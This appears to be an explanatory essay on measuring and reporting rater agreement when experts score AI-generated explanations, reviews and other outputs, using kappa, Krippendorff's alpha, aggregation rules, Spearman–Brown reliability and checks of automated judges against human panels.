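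An unclear rubric tends to produce disagreements that cluster around one word or one boundary. In a pilot for *CLAIMCHECK*, by Ou, Walden and colleagues (2025), five researchers labelled the criticisms in five paper reviews by type. Alpha was 0.78 for whether a criticism concerned novelty and 0.00 for whether it concerned clarity. Agreement on clarity was low partly because reviewers often write that it is "unclear" whether a method differs from an earlier one, which is really a complaint about novelty. Some raters also drew the line between insufficient and contradictory evidence in different places. A sentence in the instructions could settle both problems without changing anyone's opinion of a paper. The 0.78 measures agreement on whether a criticism concerned novelty, and raters who agree on that may still disagree about how novel the paper is.

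### What expert raters agree on

The study by Kim and colleagues is unusually informative about expert agreement because its raters were senior and closely matched to the material. Forty-five scientists, about half of them faculty members, judged 2,960 separate criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Each scientist picked papers they felt qualified to assess. They received written guidelines but no training session, so the figures show roughly how far experts agree without being trained to.

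The scientists first decided whether each criticism was correct. If it was, they rated its significance on three levels. Unless they found it insignificant, they then judged whether it had enough evidence. A second scientist independently judged the criticisms of 27 papers.

| Question | Criticisms that both scientists judged | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
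| Is it significant? | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Is the evidence sufficient? | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that significance is the most subjective of the three questions, yet the scientists' kappa was highest on it. Much of this contradiction is due to skew. The scientists judged most criticisms correct and well supported, which raises the agreement expected by chance on those two questions and so lowers kappa.

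Both scientists rated a criticism's significance only if both had called it correct, so the table implies that they agreed it was correct in 743 cases and incorrect in 36. In the other 129, one scientist rejected a criticism that the other accepted. When a scientist rejected a criticism, the other also rejected it only 36% of the time. The figures also imply that both scientists found the evidence insufficient in about 8 cases, and only one did in about 70. The scientists agreed that most criticisms were sound but seldom agreed on which were unsound, which seriously limits the use of such ratings to filter out bad criticisms.

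It is also surprising, because correctness seems like something experts should be able to settle. The wording of the question may partly explain the disagreement. The scientists had to say whether the main point was "correct and clearly stated", and to answer no if they had any slight doubt, so one scientist might fail a true but terse remark that another would pass. Consistent with this, kappa for correctness was 0.47 for the AI reviewers' criticisms, which came with quotations and explanations, and 0.12 for the human reviewers' criticisms, which often did not. The AI reviewers' mistakes may also have been easier to recognise.

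In other studies, agreement has been close to zero. Mohsin (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP*, had five people rate five AI systems' answers to questions about the annual reports of large technology companies. The rubric resembled the university's, with five levels for each of five categories. Ordinal alpha, calculated for each system and category, ranged from −0.07 to 0.13. Mohsin attributes the low agreement to the subjectivity of the criteria.

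That explanation doesn't fit all the results. Raters can check factual accuracy against the report, yet alpha for it averaged only 0.04 across the five systems, hardly better than the 0.02 for clarity. Differences in strictness don't explain the low agreement either, because the raters' overall averages all lay between 3.94 and 4.09. Missing knowledge is a more plausible cause. The raters are described as experts in the results section, but according to the limitations section, their backgrounds were in engineering and language processing, not finance.

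The study's design probably lowered agreement further. Most average scores were close to 4, and calculating alpha separately for each system excluded any agreement about which system was better. Nearly all the published averages are multiples of 1/21. Since there were 21 reports with ten questions each, this suggests that raters gave each system one score per report in each category rather than one per answer. If so, each score covered ten answers whose strengths and weaknesses would have partly evened out, leaving few differences for raters to agree on. Calling the criteria subjective discourages researchers from looking for such causes.

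Ryu and colleagues, by contrast, looked for shared criteria before they wrote a rubric. Three graduate students separately divided the reviews of ten papers into points, scored each point by their own standards, and recorded their reasons. Their complaints fell into five groups. When one student objected that the paper already answered a reviewer's question, or that the reviewer had misunderstood the paper, at least one other student usually made the same objection. When a student objected that a point was minor, unclear or outside the paper's scope, the others usually disagreed.

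The researchers built their rubric on the two shared objections. Even so, the median alpha in the main study was 0.55 for questions, 0.46 for criticisms with supporting reasons and 0.39 for bare assertions. One assertion was that a paper's experimental findings were "somewhat trivial". Raters had to score how factual that was, so even a question about facts can require a judgement of taste. When a criticism had several supporting reasons, some could be true and others false, and raters weighted them differently, so the researchers also had raters score each reason separately.

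### Agreement without the close calls

Some studies report a second, higher agreement figure after leaving out the cases that raters found hard to decide. Chamoun, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2024), in *Automated Focused Feedback Generation for Scientific Writing Assistance*, asked 11 researchers from their own group to compare comments that three AI systems and human reviewers had written on paragraphs from scientific papers. For each pair, the researchers chose the better comment, or a tie, on specificity, reading comprehension and helpfulness. Two people judged the same 180 comparisons. Kappa was 0.39 with ties included and 0.78 without them.

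An invented set of 100 comparisons with similar results shows how this happens.

| Two raters' answers | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|
| Both prefer the same comment | 48 |
| They prefer opposite comments | 6 |
| Both call it a tie | 12 |
| One calls it a tie and the other has a preference | 34 |

The raters agree on 60 of the 100 comparisons, and if they prefer each side about equally often, kappa is 0.40. Dropping every comparison that either rater called a tie leaves 54, of which they agree on 48, and kappa rises to 0.78. The increase comes from removing 34 disagreements and only 12 agreements, not from the raters becoming more consistent.

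The higher figure is useful because it measures how often raters who both have a preference prefer the same comment. In the invented data they nearly always do, so outright contradictions are rare. But the figure leaves out cases in which the second rater saw no difference, so it doesn't measure how often a second rater would confirm a first rater's preference. That rate is 68% in the invented data, where each rater expresses 71 preferences and the other shares 48 of them.

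Raters in the real study also chose ties often, in about 31% of comparisons for specificity and helpfulness and 50% for reading comprehension. Chamoun and colleagues report both kappas and attribute the gap to subjectivity in close cases. That is reasonable, although a rater who had lost interest might also answer "tie". The 180 comparisons come from only ten paragraphs, 18 from each, so both kappas are less certain than they would be with 180 independent comparisons.

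Researchers make the same selection on a five-level scale when they drop the 3s, or keep only items that raters placed far apart, as Baig and colleagues did with their safety proposals. The university could report agreement on the selected items if it also reported agreement on all items and the share of items it left out.

### Conference reviewing as a yardstick

Since fixed thresholds are arbitrary, some researchers compare their raters with conference reviewers, who do similar work under real conditions. The best data come from NeurIPS, whose 2014 programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent 10% of submissions to two independent committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues ran a similar experiment as programme chairs in 2021, when the conference was more than five times as large (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023).

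The two committees reached different decisions on 25.9% of the papers in 2014 and 23.0% in 2021, according to *The Review Lottery* (2026), which tests a way of estimating such noise from ordinary review data. These rates can make the decisions seem more consistent than they were, because committees reject most submissions and so agree on many rejections by chance. Kim and colleagues report that, in the same experiments, one committee rejected 49.5% of the papers that the other accepted in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021. Committees choosing at random would have rejected about three-quarters of them. Together, the published figures imply a kappa of about 0.33 in 2014 and 0.35 in 2021, so decisions were already quite arbitrary in 2014, and growth had not made them noticeably more so by 2021.

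For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had language processing researchers review written ideas without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. To measure agreement, they used half of the reviewers to pick out the best and worst quarter of the ideas and checked how often the other half sorted those ideas the same way. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement on the same measure was 66.0% at NeurIPS 2021 and 71.9% at ICLR 2024. The lower agreement on ideas is unsurprising, because conference reviewers see finished experiments, while reviewers of ideas have to imagine the results.

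A comparison like this can show that a study's raters agreed about as much as people usually do, but not that their scores are valid. Beygelzimer and colleagues describe their results as evidence of a high level of noise and subjectivity in reviewing. A university that reports a kappa of 0.34 for usefulness and adds that NeurIPS does no better has shown that its study has a typical amount of the same noise and subjectivity. Reviewers can also agree for a bad reason, as when padded reviews received higher ratings in Goldberg and colleagues' experiment.

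Later work by Si and colleagues shows that agreement among reviewers does not guarantee valid ratings. In the first study, reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the human experts' ideas. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, and other experts reviewed the resulting papers blind. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones, which closed the earlier gap. If the first study's reviewers had all been impressed by the same attractive but unworkable ideas, they would have agreed more and been just as wrong about how those ideas would turn out.

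The NeurIPS kappa is also hard to use as a fair benchmark. Each NeurIPS decision combines several reviewers' opinions, so its kappa is not directly comparable to the kappa for two single raters. In simulations in *The Review Lottery*, pairs of three-reviewer committees disagreed about as often as the real committees did in 2021, but the simulation has to match the number of reviewers per committee, among other settings. The cut-off also matters. Beygelzimer and colleagues estimate that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions, while a somewhat less selective one would not. The university should likewise expect more arbitrary choices if it picks the best five explanations for a handbook instead of the best thirty.

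### Disagreement as error or as information

Researchers who treat disagreement as error assume that each item has one right score, which the raters' mistakes obscure. They take a majority vote, have raters discuss an item until they agree, or discard items with too much disagreement. This view is useful because it leads researchers to keep looking for faults in the evaluation. A researcher who believes that factual accuracy has a right answer won't accept an alpha of 0.04 for it, and will check whether the raters knew any finance. The view also suits people who use the scores, since a student either follows an explanation or doesn't.

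The opposing view is that there may be no single right score. Lin and colleagues argue that experts often disagree about a proposal because they apply different but reasonable standards to it. Forcing them to agree would then produce a score that represents nobody's considered opinion, or only the majority's. The television study illustrates the risk of defining a quality so narrowly that everyone can apply it identically.

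The results on repeat ratings make this position harder to defend for any given disagreement. A difference in professional standards should still be there when the same people score again. If most scores change within three months, a gap between two experts may reflect only their moods at the time. Lin and colleagues give both diversity and instability as reasons why expert judgement is hard to model, but the more unstable the scores are, the less of the disagreement can be due to diversity.

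Kraus and Kroll argue that how much disagreement researchers should preserve depends on the task. They divide tasks into three types: those with an observable answer, such as counting how often a name appears in a document; those that a rubric can define well but that still leave some ambiguity; and those that require raters to draw on their own experience and beliefs. In their view, researchers should first reduce error as far as they can, then remove disagreement from the first type, preserve some in the second and preserve more in the third. They criticise researchers who keep every response to a subjective question as equally valid, since some raters will always have been tired or confused, but they also reject the idea that labels on truly subjective questions are arbitrary.

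This is sensible, but it requires someone to decide how subjective a question is, and experts don't agree about that either. The raters in the *CLAIMCHECK* pilot scored how subjective each criticism was and how far they agreed with it. Alpha was 0.13 for one of these and 0.18 for the other. (The paper's text and table differ on which is which.)

Kraus and Kroll predict that disagreement on a subjective question will follow the raters' backgrounds, which random slips would not do. This suggests a more practical test. If the university's raters who analyse measurements over time keep marking down explanations that ignore the order of the data, and the others keep passing them, the university has learned how two groups of readers differ. It would need several raters from each background, because with only three raters it couldn't separate a group's view from one person's.

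Disagreement about correctness is more plausibly treated as error. Whether multiple imputation works for every kind of missing data doesn't depend on who is asked. The university's anchors still leave some room for judgement, because the choice between a 3 and a 2 depends on which cases count as unusual. An economist and a chemist may honestly disagree about which cases those are. Their reasons would show whether they disagree about the method or about what data students are likely to have.

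Disagreements about completeness are also mostly errors, provided that raters work from the specialist's list. If one rater finds a step and another doesn't, they can check the text together. But two specialists may disagree about which precautions a beginner needs, and so about what belongs on the list. Because the university gives all raters the same list, its alpha for completeness can't reflect that disagreement.

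Clarity is harder to classify. Under the anchors, raters judge whether a new student could follow the text, so they are predicting other people's reactions. If two raters make conflicting predictions about the same student, at least one must be wrong. The university could settle many of these disputes by giving the explanation to a few new students and asking them to carry out the steps. But students differ in what they already know. If those who have taken a statistics course follow the text and the others get lost, raters who had different students in mind could both have been right, and the university would do better to write for each group than to decide between the raters.

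The case for keeping disagreement is strongest for significance, the category the university first considered, because which points matter most depends on what a reader wants to do. The case is weaker for usefulness, because the current rubric mostly has raters check how many of three listed elements an explanation contains. Two careful people should usually agree about that, so an alpha of 0.35 would be a reason to suspect the wording or the raters' attention. The anchors are this clear because they leave out most of what two experts might have valued differently. To learn about those differences, the university has to ask a separate question, such as which point in the explanation matters most for the rater's own work, and not expect the answers to match.

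## Combining divided ratings into a result and reporting it

The three raters gave the cross-validation item a 2, a 2 and a 4 for correctness. They gave it a 5, a 3 and a 2 for significance, a category in the university's first rubric that was later replaced by usefulness. The university has to turn scores like these into a decision about each explanation and a result for the model, and the rule it uses can change both.

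### What each rule hides

| Rule | Correctness (2, 2, 4) | Significance, from the first rubric (5, 3, 2) | What the result hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.7 | 3.3 | Whether the raters were close together or far apart |
| Median | 2 | 3 | How far the other scores were from the middle one |
| Majority vote | 2 | No majority | What the minority thought, and how large it was |
| Discussion to consensus | The agreed score | The agreed score | Who gave way, and why |
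| Decision by an additional rater | That person's score | That person's score | Whether someone else would have decided the same |
| Full distribution | Two 2s and one 4 | One each of 2, 3 and 5 | Very little, but it leaves the decision open |

About 30% of the papers that Mei and colleagues reviewed say how they resolved disagreements. Of these, 38% used a majority vote, 24% averaged the scores and 17% had raters reach a consensus.

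The mean uses every score, so it suits results over many explanations. For a single item, it can describe a view that no rater holds. Two raters thought the explanation would give students a wrong result, and the third thought any error was harmless. Their mean of 2.7 is closest to a 3, which the rubric anchors as an error that matters only in unusual cases.

The median limits the influence of one rater's extreme score, which helps if that rater was careless but does harm if only that rater spotted a fault. Taking the median of each category separately can also produce a set of scores that no rater gave. This happened with the cross-validation item, where the three raters' median scores for correctness, completeness, clarity and significance are 2, 4, 5 and 3.

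Taking a separate median for each category does no harm if the categories are reported separately, but some scores make sense only together. In *Thumb on the scale* (2026), judges gave each submission a difficulty and a modifier, which together imply a probability. One judge's difficulty of 17 and modifier of 9 imply the same probability, 0.65, as another's difficulty of 11 and modifier of 3. In 307 of 378 cases, taking separate medians gave a different difficulty from combining the judges' probabilities.

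Majority voting is risky when errors are easy to miss. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, had medical professionals, students in medical fields and AI researchers mark factual errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. At least two people checked each of 1,741 sections that contained claims. They disagreed about 402 sections and unanimously found an error in only 6. Medical experts then reviewed the disputed sections, along with others that a language model had flagged. By the paper's figures, they confirmed about 84% of the errors that the first raters had marked, so discarding every minority objection would have missed many real errors. But the experts had read the comments of whoever suspected an error, which may have inclined them to agree.

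If an additional rater makes the decision, the result depends on who that rater is. Cecil and Freedman got a second medical expert's opinion on 114 sections. The two experts agreed on 81% of them, but alpha was only 0.05. Both found an error in 90 sections, and neither did in 2. They disagreed on the other 22, so the final label would have depended on which expert was assigned the section.

Discussion is good at exposing misreadings, as it did for the safety proposals of Baig and colleagues. It has been less useful in research funding. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* cites studies in which panel discussions reduced disagreement among reviewers without making the final score more reliable. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion changed the funding outcome for only 10–13% of proposals.

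It makes sense to keep the full distribution of ratings when people can reasonably disagree on a question. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation practice, argues that majority votes discard minority views on such questions. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) keeps all five listeners' votes on the emotion in a recording. If two emotions tie and researchers pick one as the official label, a model that chooses the other is marked wrong, even though just as many listeners chose it. The paper adds that five votes give only a rough estimate of how a whole population would answer, and three votes give a rougher one.

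The university can use different rules for different purposes. To summarize the model's overall performance, it could report mean scores and the number of scores at each level. Before publishing any explanation that even one rater scored 1 or 2 for correctness, it could have a specialist check the disputed passage.

### Why an average can be steadier than its raters

Raters may rarely agree on individual explanations and still produce a reliable average. Each score depends partly on the explanation, which is the same for everyone, and partly on the rater's own tastes and mistakes. Averaging the scores cancels out some of the differences between raters and keeps the effect of the explanation itself.

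The *Spearman–Brown formula* estimates how much this helps. If r is the reliability of one rater's scores, the reliability of the average of k raters is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Suppose r is 0.30, meaning that differences between explanations account for 30% of the variance in single scores and other influences account for 70%. The average of three raters then has a reliability of 0.90 / 1.60, or 0.56, and the average of ten has a reliability of 3.00 / 3.70, or 0.81. Averaging ten raters reduces the variance from other influences from 70 to 7 but leaves the 30 from differences between explanations unchanged, and 30 out of 37 is 0.81.

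A value of 0.30 is not unusually low for expert judgement. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites single-rater reliabilities of 0.19 to 0.23 from several studies of research proposals, although two other studies found more agreement. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, which concerns recovery from spinal surgery, the reliability of accuracy scores was 0.25 for one rater and 0.50 for the average of three. For clarity scores it was 0.21 and 0.45, so the paper calls its comparisons of models on clarity provisional.

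Researchers can also use the formula to decide how many raters to recruit. *PainterBench* (2026), which evaluates drawings, rearranges it to find how many raters are needed for the average rating to have a reliability of at least 0.75. The number is 3 × (1 − r) / r, rounded up, which is seven raters if r is 0.30. The university's alpha of 0.35 for usefulness is roughly a single-rater reliability, so the average of its three raters has a reliability of about 0.62, and reaching 0.75 would take six raters.

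Merging rating levels before averaging can make the result less reliable. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), people rated forecasters' written reasoning on five levels, and pairs of raters had an average correlation of 0.33. When the researchers reduced the scores to two groups, 3 or below and above 3, the correlation fell to 0.15. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of three raters would have a reliability of about 0.60 with five levels and 0.35 with two. Researchers who need a pass or fail result should therefore usually average the ratings first and then apply the cut-off.

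The formula assumes that added raters are as reliable as the existing ones and have the same average correlation with the other raters. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* treats its estimate as an upper bound because its automated judges were deliberately chosen from different model families. The formula also assumes that raters' errors are unrelated and that the items vary in quality as much as those used to estimate r.

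With enough raters, researchers can test part of this by randomly splitting them into two groups and correlating the groups' averages. *SCRIBE* (2026) used groups of four and needed the formula only to go from four raters to eight. The result was within 0.005 of its main estimate.

Averaging does not remove a bias that all raters share. If every rater scores long explanations half a level too high, the average for those explanations will also be half a level too high, however many raters there are. The bias even raises the reliability calculated with the formula, because it makes the raters' scores rise and fall together. The university would have to test for it another way, for example by padding some explanations with filler, as Goldberg and colleagues did with reviews.

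### Comparing two models when raters differ

Suppose a second model explains the same sixty methods. Rater A gives the first model an average of 4.0 and the second 3.6, while the stricter rater C gives them 3.0 and 2.6. Both raters prefer the first model by 0.4. But if C scored only the first model and A only the second, the second would appear better by 0.6. Having the same raters score both models removes this problem, because each rater's strictness affects both averages equally.

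When that isn't possible for every explanation, researchers can estimate the separate influences with a *mixed-effects model*, a statistical model that treats each score as a sum:

score = overall average + effect of the AI model + rater's strictness + difficulty of the method + remainder

*ScholarEval* (2025), which evaluates feedback on research ideas, used such a model because some experts may score consistently higher or lower than others. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of creative proposals by teams, differences in raters' strictness accounted for just over half of the random variation in scores, while differences between proposals within a team accounted for about 4%. The study still detected a difference of 0.39 points between experimental conditions (95% interval 0.11 to 0.67), and the direction of the result stayed the same when the researchers left out any one rater.

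Leaving out each rater in turn is useful because raters can differ in more than strictness. If one rater particularly likes the first AI model's style, having everyone score both models does not cancel that preference. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) accounts for such preferences by adding a term for each rater's leaning towards each AI model.

Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, show how much that term can matter. Three Bangla speakers scored how well emojis chosen by eight AI models captured the emotion of 290 sentences, and every rater scored every model on every sentence. An ordinary test, which treats the sentences as a sample but the raters as fixed, found clear differences between the models, with a p-value (the chance of differences at least this large if the models were equally good) below 10⁻¹⁶. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated the raters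 as a sample too, the p-value was 0.76.

Removing one rater changed the winner in two of three cases, and Claude 3 Haiku came first or last depending on who was left out. This was partly because one rater gave about a third of a point more for each extra emoji, while the number of emojis mattered little to the others. Rating more sentences would only have measured these three people's preferences more precisely. Sadab and Sakhawat estimate that a reliable ranking would need 27 raters, but even that may be too few because the raters' disagreements about the models were larger than the average differences between models. Three raters could detect only large, consistent differences, so a p-value of 0.76 does not show that the models are equally good.

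The confidence interval for a difference between two models should reflect the choice of both items and raters. In each bootstrap round, the university would resample its three raters and its sixty methods, then recalculate the difference from the drawn raters' scores for both models on the drawn methods.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tested what happens when researchers sample ratings without tracking who gave them. They used 350 conversations, each rated for safety by the same 123 people, and simulated two AI models, one of which they had deliberately made worse. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value was 0.045 when they sampled raters and kept each person's ratings together, and 0.019 when they sampled ratings separately for each conversation. The lower p-value overstates the evidence because the second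 method treats ratings from the same person as independent.

This bootstrap is crude with three raters, because there are only ten possible panels and one draw in nine consists of the same person three times. The university should therefore also report the difference between the models for each rater. If all three favour the same model, that is mildly reassuring, but three raters choosing by coin toss would also agree one time in four.

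### Checking an automated judge against an average

Averages can also make an automated judge look better than the people it imitates. In the emotional support study by Chi and colleagues, the two trained raters had a kappa of only 0.40 with each other on endorsement. Claude Sonnet 5 had a kappa of 0.65 with the average of their scores, and Qwen3.8-Max had 0.63. Chi and colleagues warn against concluding that the models outperformed the experts, because an average is easier to match than one expert's scores.

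The same gap appears when all the raters are human. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), eighty trained raters scored recordings of language learners. The correlation between two raters' scores averaged 0.39, but a single rater's correlation with the average of all eighty was 0.57 to 0.62, depending on the category.

The university can estimate how large the advantage should be. If r is the reliability of one rater and R is the reliability of the panel's average, another equally reliable human should correlate with that average at about √(r × R). If r is taken as 0.40 for the two experts on endorsement, R is 0.57 and the expected correlation is 0.48. A third expert would therefore also have seemed to beat the first two, but still have scored below both models.

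This does not settle the matter in the models' favour, because the 0.40 comes from only sixty replies and its interval runs from 0.04 to 0.64. At the top of that interval, a third expert would be expected to reach about 0.71, which is above both models. (The calculation is approximate, since it is meant for correlations and not for kappa.)

Published studies still compare agreement with combined labels directly to agreement between individual raters. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares automated judges with the combined labels of five experts and concludes that the judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. For the validity of proposed laws, the judge's kappa with the combined labels was 0.82, while kappas between pairs of experts ranged from 0.82 to 0.91. The judge therefore only equalled the lowest-scoring pair, even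 though combined labels are easier to match than a single expert's.

A fairer check compares the judge with each person separately. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) did this with three human raters. For audio clarity, the raters' average rank correlation was 0.47 with each other and 0.25 with the judge. Researchers can also hold out one person at a time and test whether the judge or that person agrees better with the rest, as *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) does.

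That test requires the same people to rate every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a sample of items and at least three human scores for each, replaces one human score with the judge's, and recalculates alpha. By default, a judge passes if the researchers can be confident that the replacement raises disagreement by less than 10%. Across 20 datasets, 18 models passed in 35% of cases with a standard prompt, and in 47% when each used its best prompt.

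Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items are often enough, so the university's 60 may be too few. They also advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2. A pass means the judge preserves what the raters have in common, including any mistakes they share.

### What papers report

Readers can judge these choices only if a paper describes them, and many papers don't. Mei and colleagues read 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025 that used people to evaluate long generated texts. The median number of raters was three. Of the papers with more than one rater, 51% reported agreement. None used a power analysis, which estimates before a study how many ratings are needed to detect a difference of a given size. Mei and colleagues looked for twenty details in each paper, and more than half of the papers gave seven or fewer, even though any mention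 of a detail counted.

In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) surveyed more papers but read them less directly. They used a language model to extract details of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers reported raters' expertise for 86.5% of tasks but their training for only 18.7%, and released guidelines for 34.1%. Readers of a typical paper therefore learn whether the raters were experts, but not what training they had in using the scale. Studies that evaluated models gave fewer details than studies that built datasets.

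Comparing the extraction model with labels that people had settled by discussion could have overstated its agreement with them. Its alpha was 0.606 with those labels, compared with 0.585 between individual people. Kunilovskaya and colleagues therefore also compared the model with people's original labels and found 0.602, so the settled labels gave it almost no advantage. Their sample may make the field look better than it is, because they searched for papers that mention human annotation in the title or abstract.

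Mei and colleagues suggest that a single paragraph can hold most of what readers need, and offer one about their own study as a template. That paragraph gives 73% agreement and a kappa of 0.54 for yes-or-no questions, but their methods section gives 81% and 0.51. Researchers should therefore write this paragraph last, from the final analysis. The university's version might read as follows, with invented figures.

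> Three raters scored one model's explanations of sixty research methods, which the researchers drew at random from recent papers. As of October 2026, each rater was fluent in English and had been a primary author of at least two peer-reviewed papers using such methods. The researchers checked these conditions against public records, excluded anyone who had worked on the model or the study, and paid raters €40 an hour. The rubric (Appendix A) describes five levels each of correctness, completeness, clarity and usefulness. Training used forty other explanations: 5 worked examples, 10 for a pilot with discussion, and 25 for a test of the final rubric. The raters then scored all sixty explanations alone, in different random orders. The analysis omits 3 "cannot judge" answers out of 720. Krippendorff's alpha for ordered levels was 0.72 for correctness (95% interval 0.60 to 0.81), 0.65 for completeness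 (0.52 to 0.76), 0.55 for clarity (0.40 to 0.68) and 0.35 for usefulness (0.19 to 0.50). The intervals come from 5,000 bootstrap samples of explanations and do not reflect the choice of raters. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the three-rater averages have estimated reliabilities of 0.89, 0.85, 0.79 and 0.62. The results are means of the three raters' scores, and Appendix B gives the number of scores at each level. A specialist outside the panel checked the disputed passage in each of the 11 explanations that any rater gave a 1 or 2 for correctness. The university withheld the 7 in which the specialist confirmed a serious error. The researchers excluded no raters and have published every individual score.
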